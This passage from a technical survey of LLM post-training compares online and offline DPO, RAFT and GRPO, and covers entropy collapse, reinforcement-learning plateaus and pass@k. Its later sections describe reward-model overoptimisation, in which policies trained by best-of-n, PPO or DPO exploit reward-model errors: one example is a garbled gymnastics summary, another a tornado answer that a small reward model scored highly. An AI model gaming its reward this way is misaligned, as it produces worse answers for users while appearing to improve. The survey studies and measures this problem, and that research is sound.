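Swamy and colleagues use the term "online DPO" differently from Lanchantin and colleagues. Swamy's team sampled 25 answers per prompt from the starting policy, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the best and the worst. Lanchantin and colleagues would call this offline, because the answers were not refreshed during training. The 10-to-12-point gap therefore measures the benefit of replacing the original pairs with the model's own answers, scored by a reward model.

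Another of their tests separates this benefit from the benefit of refreshing the answers. When the starting policy had also generated the original pairs and GPT-4o had labeled them, replacing them with newly scored answers from that policy helped little. But sampling again from the policy after DPO training, and training on those answers, still improved the policy.

### Testing the argument

Swamy and colleagues first checked whether summaries are easy to judge. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected best-of-n answers almost as well as reward models the policy's size, and larger ones brought no clear improvement. This supports their premise for summaries, but other tasks may be harder to judge. Ivison and colleagues, for example, found that a larger reward model clearly improved best-of-16.

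If the argument is right, the gap should also disappear when writing is as easy as judging. For two-word summaries, online DPO's advantage fell to about one percentage point. But there are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset can also cover them better, and the result fits both explanations.

Another test made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written summary in the same order. The reward model would need the human summary to score accurately, and a policy with that summary could copy it. As predicted, online DPO brought no improvement. A simpler explanation is that the reward model couldn't predict the scores well enough to help.

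A DPO policy can judge answers through its implicit rewards, but it usually does so less accurately than a separate reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy doesn't have to learn to write correct answers before it can recognise them, which was one proposed explanation for the lower accuracy.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a correct answer, and training doubles the probability of each correct answer. DPO's implicit reward depends on the change from the reference model, so every correct answer now scores higher than every incorrect one. But the model's chance of generating a correct answer is still only two in a billion.

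They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with the DPO loss failed to write any correct routes, even though it identified the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model.

Razin and colleagues instead trace the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. They trained several small models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both the separate and the implicit reward models ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the separate reward models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones were about 2% accurate because they almost always scored the agreeing answer below the disagreeing one.

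This can happen because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one. If training makes "Yes" more likely, it may make "Certainly" less likely, even though the two mean the same thing. A separate reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, which is more likely to reflect the answer's meaning. But implicit rewards did about as well or better when Razin and colleagues trained models on general conversations and tested them on mathematics and code.

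These findings weaken one explanation for why DPO policies judge answers poorly, but they don't refute Swamy and colleagues' main claim. The model that could recognise Hamiltonian cycles but not write them shows that judging can be easier than writing. A separate reward model that generalises to new wordings can also transfer that ability to the policy by scoring fresh answers.

Neither account fully explains the results of Lanchantin and colleagues. Their offline and online runs used the same reward model, and for mathematics they used a verifier that required no training. The benefit of fresh answers must therefore come at least partly from training on what the updated policy writes.

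### When fresh samples reinforce themselves

Training on fresh answers also has a risk, because the policy influences its own future training data. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied this mathematically for IPO in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. The optimal policy follows the formula from the first section, with e^(w/β) in place of e^(r/β), where w is an answer's chance of beating an answer drawn from the training samples.

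Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and 60% of people prefer A. Then w is 0.1 higher for A than for B, whatever mix of the two the developer samples. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes A e^1 ≈ 2.7 times as likely as B, so A has a probability of 73%.

If the reference model stays frozen, later rounds give the same result. But if the developer makes each new policy the next reference model, every round multiplies the odds of A by 2.7. After ten rounds, A has a probability of 99.995%, even though 40% of people prefer B.

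Preferences can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Chen and colleagues proved that training can then keep switching between answers if the updates are large and most samples come from the current policy. They also derived conditions under which training settles, and found similar behaviour in DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues had to update the reference model to keep online DPO stable in mathematics, so freezing it does not always work.

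### Offline methods that kept up in 2026

Two projects from January 2026 show that offline training can still produce strong models. Lu and colleagues trained PCL-Reasoner-V1.5, the 32-billion-parameter mathematics model described earlier, on answers from its own SFT version. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. These gains amount to about 1.6 and 0.4 problems. The average answer also became 36% longer on AIME 2024 and 53% longer on AIME 2025.

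The final model beat others built from the same base model, including some trained with online reinforcement learning. But its SFT version had already beaten one of these, Skywork-OR1-32B, on both tests. That version had learned from 666,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much stronger model from a family whose reasoning ability comes partly from reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues did not train the same SFT model with GRPO, so we don't know whether fresh answers would have improved it more. They acknowledge that the best answers in the dataset limit what offline training can achieve.

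Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to research questions on the web. They fine-tuned it on 33,000 examples collected with proprietary models. They then sampled new attempts from this agent, had a language model score them, and trained it with DPO on about 21,000 pairs. The table compares the resulting agent with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning.

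| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT | OffSeeker, offline DPO | WebExplorer-8B, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent wins on three benchmarks, but they had different training data, so the scores don't show which method is better. The gain over each agent's own SFT version is more informative, and by that measure online training sometimes adds much more than offline DPO. Offline DPO added 1.0 to 3.9 points to OffSeeker. Online reinforcement learning added 6.7 to 15.8 points to WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, but changed DeepDive-9B by only −0.6 to +3.0 points.

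Both offline projects began with a strong SFT model and trained it on its own answers. Tang and colleagues also found that this kind of offline data worked best. Offline training is especially attractive for web agents because each fresh attempt requires real searches. In a trial by Zhou and colleagues, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Collecting their offline dataset also required web searches, but they could reuse it in every later training run.

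## Why do simple baselines level off while RL keeps improving?

On mathematics problems scored by a verifier, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RAFT) can learn faster than GRPO at first, then slow down while GRPO keeps improving. This is probably because training only on correct answers makes the policy's answers more alike, so later samples contain less to learn from. But GRPO's final lead was less than one percentage point in the experiment that found this pattern, and reinforcement learning also levels off in longer runs.

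### GRPO's lead over RAFT++

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared RAFT with several reinforcement-learning methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The training prompts came from Numina-Math, which has about 860,000 problems with known answers. In each iteration, the policy generated four answers to each of 1,024 prompts, and a verifier scored each answer +1 if correct and −1 otherwise. The researchers tuned the batch sizes and learning rate for every method.

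They also introduced RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT, because RAFT can also take several gradient steps on one batch.

The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Reinforce is the basic policy-gradient method with clipping, and Reinforce-Rej is a version that skips prompts whose four answers are all correct or all wrong.

| Method | Trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
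|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairs of answers | 48.8 | Not reported |
| RAFT | Correct answers | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | All answers | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | All answers | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | Correct answers | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | All answers | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | All answers to prompts with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama, so RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's improvement over the starting model on Qwen and 95% on Llama. With Qwen, RAFT++ beat GRPO on one of the three benchmarks, Olympiad Bench (43.3 against 42.2). PPO finished below RAFT++ on both models, by 3.6 and 0.7 points, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general beats rejection sampling.

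During training, RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO until about iteration 100, when the policy had generated roughly 400,000 answers. It then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. On both models, policy entropy fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO, and RAFT++ slowed once its entropy had settled at a low level.

Clipping made a larger difference than the choice between RAFT++ and GRPO. Adding the probability ratio and clipping improved RAFT by 3.8 points on Qwen, but adding the ratio alone made RAFT worse. Ahmadian and colleagues had found that removing clipping did no harm, but they used learned reward models and a different algorithm. Xiong and colleagues suggest that clipping is rarely needed but prevents serious damage when a token's probability changes a lot.

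### How training on successes makes answers more alike

Suppose a policy can answer an algebra problem in four ways: its usual correct method (40% probability), a rarer correct method (5%), a common mistake (45%) and a rare mistake (10%). In a batch of four answers, two use the usual correct method and two make the common mistake.

For simplicity, suppose an update multiplies the probability of a sampled success by 1.5 and that of a sampled failure by 0.5, then rescales all four probabilities to add up to 100%.

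| Update | Usual correct method | Rare correct method | Common mistake | Rare mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 5% | 45% | 10% |
| Raise successes only | 50.0% | 4.2% | 37.5% | 8.3% |
| Lower failures only | 51.6% | 6.5% | 29.0% | 12.9% |
| Do both | 61.5% | 5.1% | 23.1% | 10.3% |

Raising the probability of only the successful answers in a batch makes a rare correct method less likely if it didn't appear in that batch. Lowering the probability of the failed answers makes that method more likely, because the probability taken from a common mistake goes to every other answer. Rare mistakes also become more likely, and a later batch would have to correct them.

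The difference grows with repetition. If every batch contains the same mix of answers, four updates on successes alone raise the probability of the usual method to 77% and cut that of the rare one to 1.9%. Training on both successes and failures brings the usual method to 77% after two rounds and leaves the rare one at 4.3%. Four new samples would then include the rare method 16% of the time, compared with 7% after training on successes alone. This matters if some harder problems can only be solved with the rare method.

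RAFT also keeps training on problems that the policy already solves. When all four answers are correct, the prompt contributes nothing to GRPO's update, while RAFT trains the policy to imitate whichever correct methods are in the batch. RAFT's updates on these prompts cancel out on average, but a method that is missing from several batches in a row can become so rare that the policy hardly ever samples it again.

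Using failures helps only when batches are small. Averaged over all the answers a policy might give to a prompt, a gradient step on the correct answers alone points in the same direction as one that compares every answer's reward with the mean, because the average gradient of ln π over the policy's own answers is zero. Using failures can therefore slow the loss of rare answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy keeps them.

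Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, used a simplified model in which reasoning is a path through a tree of steps. They proved that with exact gradients and no KL penalty, RAFT, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO all eventually drive the probability of rare correct paths towards zero. This happens because the policy samples common correct paths more often, so training reinforces them more. Skipping easy questions and adding a KL penalty both helped preserve the rare paths.

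### How much entropy explains

Xiong and colleagues tested the link between entropy and the slowdown by raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%. With a 20% limit, updates stop raising the probability of a token that starts at 2% once it reaches 2.4%, while a token that starts at 90% can rise to 100%. A higher limit therefore mainly helps unlikely tokens. On Llama, the higher limit kept the entropy of RAFT++ steadier, and the modified version did better than the original late in training.

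Policies trained with reinforcement learning lose entropy too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successful answers makes the policy less varied, so it explores less, finds fewer new successes and reinforces an even narrower set. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), runs whose entropy collapsed early generally had worse test results. Adding a loss term that rewards entropy improved the results.

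*UloRL* (2025) traces the entropy collapse to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability. When training skipped these tokens, entropy rose in all three models tested. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also attributes most of the collapse to tokens with positive advantages, which is consistent with entropy falling faster in RAFT++. But the same paper reports that performance can improve without any loss of entropy, and that the relationship depends heavily on the task. Low entropy is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't replace measuring accuracy.

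### Prompts with only wrong answers

Training on wrong answers doesn't always help. On Llama, plain Reinforce scored 24.2, below even the original RAFT. Reinforce gives every wrong answer a reward of −1, so on a prompt with four wrong answers, it makes all four less likely without an example of a better one.

Xiong and colleagues tested several changes to Reinforce on this model:

| Change to Reinforce | Effect |
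|---|---|
| Skip prompts with only wrong answers | Large increase in reward |
| Skip prompts with only correct answers | Little improvement |
| Skip both (Reinforce-Rej) | Slightly higher reward and steadier entropy |
| Skip both and divide by the standard deviation | Little further improvement |
| Subtract the prompt's mean reward | No increase in reward, higher KL divergence |

They conclude that GRPO does well mainly because it ignores prompts whose answers all get the same score, especially those with only wrong answers. The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If all four answers score −1, subtracting their mean gives each an advantage of zero, so the prompt drops out just as it does in GRPO. Yet subtracting the mean alone didn't raise the reward. Skipping these prompts clearly helped Reinforce, but it may not be the whole reason for GRPO's success.

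Prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong can also be useful for training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. This raised pass@256 (the share of problems that at least one of 256 answers solves) above the starting model's level on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes reduced pass@256.

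The two studies used different models and measures. Making a model's common mistakes less likely may spread probability over more approaches, which helps when the model has 256 attempts. But average accuracy may barely improve, or even fall, if most of the alternatives are also wrong.

### Reinforcement learning also levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how accuracy changes with training compute. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems scored by a verifier. Accuracy on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

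R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is accuracy after compute C, R₀ is the starting accuracy, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value fitted for the recommended recipe in one test, a run achieves 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

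In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted accuracy at 100,000. Reinforcement learning was still improving accuracy late in the run, but more and more slowly, towards a ceiling the researchers had estimated in advance.

The ceiling for reinforcement learning depends on the training recipe. Calculating the output layer at 32-bit precision raised the ceiling of one early version of the recipe from 52% to 61%. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also raised it. Runs with small batches sometimes led at first and then fell behind, as simple baselines can.

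Two of the changes that raised the ceiling removed prompts from which the policy could learn little more. One dropped prompts whose answers all received the same score, as Reinforce-Rej does. The other permanently removed prompts once the policy solved them at least 90% of the time. But when Khatri and colleagues removed individual components from the full recipe, most of the runs had similar ceilings and differed mainly in how quickly they approached them.

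Three runs with identical settings gave an estimated error margin of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling. GRPO led RAFT++ by less than that on both models. The margin comes from a different experiment, but it suggests that Xiong and colleagues would have needed several runs per method to tell which one finishes higher.

According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), accuracy usually plateaus only at a late stage that most runs with limited compute never reach. Before then, it rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each doubling adds about the same amount. In mathematics, this trend was highly reliable for predictions up to twice the compute already used, but it was less reliable for coding and planning. A method whose curve is still rising when training stops may therefore still plateau with more compute.

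Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the MATH training set. Accuracy on new problems leveled off at about 72% after epoch 5, while the success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%. By the end, 64% of training went to problems that the model answered correctly at least seven times out of eight, up from 16% at the start.

### GRPO after RAFT

If RAFT levels off because it ignores failures, switching to GRPO should restart progress. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PhysProver* with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes mathematical proofs. They trained it to prove physics theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The table shows how many of 250 test theorems each version proved in at least one of 16 attempts.

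| Training | Theorems proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 34.0% |
| One round of RAFT | 89 | 35.6% |
| GRPO from the starting model | 91 | 36.4% |
| RAFT, then 30 steps of GRPO | 89 | 35.6% |

Running GRPO after RAFT brought no improvement when both used the same prompts. The number of theorems proved varied from 87 to 90 between steps 5 and 25, with no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues note that developers usually use different prompts for the two stages.

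Low entropy doesn't easily explain this failure. Perplexity is lower when a model gives its own answers a higher probability per token. On the training prompts, it was 1.32 after RAFT and 1.14 after GRPO run from the starting model, so the RAFT model was less certain. On the test prompts, it was almost equal, at 1.19 after RAFT and 1.21 after GRPO.

The differences in accuracy are also very small. GRPO from the starting model proved only two more theorems than RAFT. This experiment is therefore a reason to try new prompts after RAFT, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning can't improve a model already trained with RAFT.

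### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If it only improves reliability, the starting model's abilities limit how far training can go.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) uses pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k answers solves. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. If training raises the first to 60% and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy rises from 6% to 30%. But pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%, because the model no longer ever solves the second problem.

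Across mathematics, code and image problems, all with verifiable rewards, the RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost no problems that the starting model couldn't.

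Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The starting model gave at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The trained model's lower entropy explains only part of the result. When its sampling temperature was raised until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly, but it still fell behind the starting model.

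PPO, GRPO, RLOO and three other reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored 42.6 to 43.9 points below the starting model's pass@256 on problems similar to the training set. Even if the starting model sets the limit, none of these algorithms came close to it. A plateau therefore doesn't mean that a method has reached the limit of what the starting model can do.

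Chen and colleagues dispute the conclusion that training adds nothing new. They followed problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable early in training. Over time, however, the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems that it could previously solve, so pass@256 on two benchmarks fell from 75.2% at epoch 5 to 70.6% at epoch 20. Single-attempt accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% over the same epochs.

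The starting model may already have had a small chance of solving the problems that became solvable. If it solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it would still fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Training could then make a very rare success more common without teaching a new method. A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so the dispute is partly about how rare a success must have been before training for us to call it a new ability.

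Later work has mostly made the claim more conditional:

- *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning is safest on problems where correct answers already appear often enough. It can do harm on problems that the model solves only after many attempts. The suggested remedy is to keep the policy close to the starting model on those problems.
- *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar consensus. Training makes existing successes more reliable and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what the model can do.
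- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors.

Training length may also matter. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported that the model learned solution strategies it didn't have at the start.

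Imitation can extend a model's range if the examples come from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at both small and large k. RAFT lacks this advantage because it trains on the policy's own answers.

### Do these results apply to human preferences?

All the plateau experiments above used verifiers. The best evidence on learned reward models comes from Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They separated the effects of sampling new answers and of lowering the probability of bad ones, and they call the latter a negative gradient.

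| | Raises good answers only | Also lowers bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed answers** | Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers | DPO |
| **Fresh answers** | RAFT | PPO, online DPO |

In some of one study's tests, the true score depended only on an answer's length, so it was known even though the policy trained on a learned reward model. In one test, shorter answers were always better, so the best answers were very unlikely under the reference model. Fresh sampling and negative gradients both helped, and online DPO, which combines them, did best. In another test, the best answers were of average length and already common, and all the methods did about equally well.

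The same advantages appeared with more realistic preferences. On AlpacaFarm, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model and judged it with a separate reward model. Using more recently generated samples improved both REINFORCE and a RAFT-like method that weights answers by their scores. DPO also beat supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, both on AlpacaFarm and with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback.

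Their explanation appears to conflict with the idea that training on failures keeps answers varied. They argue that imitation spreads probability over all the good answers, while negative gradients help the policy concentrate quickly on a few. Much of the probability taken from a bad answer goes to the answers that are already most likely.

Whether training on failures preserves variety depends on which failures the policy samples. Lowering the probability of a common mistake, as in the algebra example, frees probability for rarer alternatives, while lowering that of an already rare answer mainly strengthens the most likely ones.

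The findings about prompts with only wrong answers apply less directly to training on preferences. A learned reward model rarely gives two different answers the same score, so almost every group of answers has a best and a worst. GRPO therefore seldom skips a prompt, even if all the answers are bad, and RAFT always trains on the best one. A developer could skip groups whose best score is low, but scores aren't on the same scale for every prompt.

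Fresh samples and negative gradients should still help with many preference tasks. Tajwar and colleagues note that people often prefer much longer answers than the reference model usually gives, so the highest-scoring answers tend to be uncommon at the start of training. This is consistent with RLOO's small lead over rejection-sampling fine-tuning in tests by Ahmadian and colleagues.

These experiments don't show whether the advantage grows over a long run, as it did when GRPO overtook RAFT++. Testing that would require human judges or a separate reward model to evaluate outputs throughout training, to detect overoptimisation.

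## When does further optimisation make the answers worse?

Further optimisation makes answers worse once the policy gains more from the reward model's mistakes than from real improvements. Quality peaks and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers have seen this pattern with best-of-n and PPO, and a similar one with DPO. This decline differs from the levelling off in the previous section, where the policy's answers became too alike.

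### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

A reward model's score is an estimate, so it equals the answer's true quality plus an error. Picking the highest score favours good answers and also lucky errors. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the best of 16 answers scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 points above average. Only half of that is real. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general rule:

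expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Under these assumptions, further optimisation can become wasteful but doesn't make the answers worse, because quality still rises whenever the score does. Quality can fall only if the reward model's errors get worse on the answers that optimisation finds. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length stops helping.

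OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, an article on the work of Stiennon and colleagues, describes a test in which people judged summaries from policies trained against one learned reward model with different KL penalties. People liked the summaries best when their predicted score was about that of the 99th percentile of human-written ones, and quality fell as the predicted score rose further. One overoptimised summary, of a Reddit post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in swearing.

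### Measuring the peak

Human judgements are too expensive to trace this curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

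Two formulas fit the gold score, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The coefficient a sets how much the gold score rises with distance before the reward model's errors dominate, and b sets how quickly those errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The PPO formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

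The gain from best-of-n peaks where its derivative, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The paper shows the fitted coefficients only in graphs, so we use invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2. The peak is then at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. This corresponds to n ≈ 1,400 by the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n.

For PPO, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.48, at d = 7.4 (55 nats).

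| KL divergence, nats | n for best-of-n | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | **1.25** | 1.04 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 55 | Out of reach | | **1.48** |
| 100 | Out of reach | | 1.40 |

In this example, best-of-16 achieves 79% of the highest possible gain, and the gain is still close to that maximum at 60,000 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

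KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing best-of-n with PPO, so the table is only weak evidence that best-of-n is more efficient at first and overoptimises sooner. In best-of-n, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In PPO, each step starts from the result of the last, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also increase its KL divergence through changes that affect neither score, such as switching from American to British spelling. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the curves looked much more alike, though PPO had the lower gold score at first and reached a higher peak.

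A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better level than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner.

The gold model stands in for human judges but can differ from them, as one of the paper's examples shows. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about tornadoes, which raised the small model's score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the correct answer. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one, but not the further gap caused by people's labelling mistakes.

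### DPO has the same problem

DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a different loss), each at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

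For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a small β, which lets the policy move further from the reference model, most runs did best after a quarter of the training data and declined during the rest of the first epoch. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately. IPO, which gives the gap between the two answers a fixed target, declined less, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

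Gao's PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show which formula describes DPO.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the preference pairs constrain the policy. As in the earlier example with answers A, B and C, DPO can lower its loss while moving probability to answers that no one has rated. For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards was closely related to the win rate. A fall in the probability of preferred answers didn't reliably signal a decline either, because the win rate at first improved as that probability fell. To detect the decline, a developer has to generate answers from several checkpoints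 and judge them.

### When a larger n hurts best-of-n

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail when best-of-n sampling uses a large n. Suppose every ordinary answer has a true quality of 0.5 and scores 0.5, but one answer in 1,000 is worthless, with a true quality of 0, and scores 1. The average squared error is only 0.001. Best-of-16 returns a worthless answer 1.6% of the time, best-of-1,000 63% of the time and best-of-5,000 99% of the time.

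Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version. Once n is large enough, the amount by which best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy is at most a constant times

R × C × ln(R/ε) / n + ε × √n

R is the highest possible reward, and ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base model's answers. C measures coverage and is larger when the base model rarely gives the answers that the comparison policy often gives. As n grows, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, while the second grows because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model scores too highly. The best n and the point where quality starts to fall vary between prompts, and a service's operators usually can't know either.

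Like soft best-of-n, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, inference-time pessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It aims to return each answer with probability

π₀(y | x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − λ) / β)

where π₀ is the base model, β sets the caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The system first estimates λ from n sampled answers. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted.

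An answer's weight rises in proportion to its score above λ, so its probability can't grow without limit. In the example with β = 0.1, λ is about 0.4 and the worthless answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.4) / 0.1 = 6. Its probability rises from 0.1% to 0.6% and stays there however many samples the system draws. However, the rule would still return this rare answer only 0.6% of the time if it really were excellent.

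In theory, cutting the reward model's error to an eighth of its original size cuts the worst-case shortfall to about a quarter for a perfectly tuned best-of-n, but to an eighth for the cautious rule.

The practical results were more modest. The table shows the percentage improvement in GSM8K accuracy over Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Learned reward models selected the answers, and accuracy was measured against the known solutions.

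| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimism, best β |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than a single answer, and pessimism prevented the loss. With the two strongest, pessimism did not help. Many differences on this and two other benchmarks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but kept n at 8,192. With the weakest reward model, a smaller n would have done better. They suspect that best-of-n suits questions with a single right answer, and that it would do worse if the test also judged the reasoning.

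### Three epochs of PPO

When to stop depends on which quality matters. Ivison and colleagues extended their best PPO run, with a 13-billion-parameter policy and a 70-billion-parameter learned reward model, from one epoch to three. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Benchmark | What happened over three epochs |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged by GPT-4) | Kept rising |
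| GSM8K (known answers) | Peaked after one epoch, then fell |
| IFEval (checked by a program) | Peaked after half an epoch, then fell |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | Hardly changed |

AlpacaEval 2 can't show when the policy starts to exploit the reward model's preferences, because the reward model learned from the same judge, GPT-4. The policy may have learned to write answers that GPT-4 in particular rates highly. Anyone relying on that benchmark alone would have trained for three epochs or longer. The pattern comes from a single run, so the exact peaks could shift in another. In pilot experiments, though, training beyond one epoch also brought no improvement, and some runs collapsed.

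### Length bias

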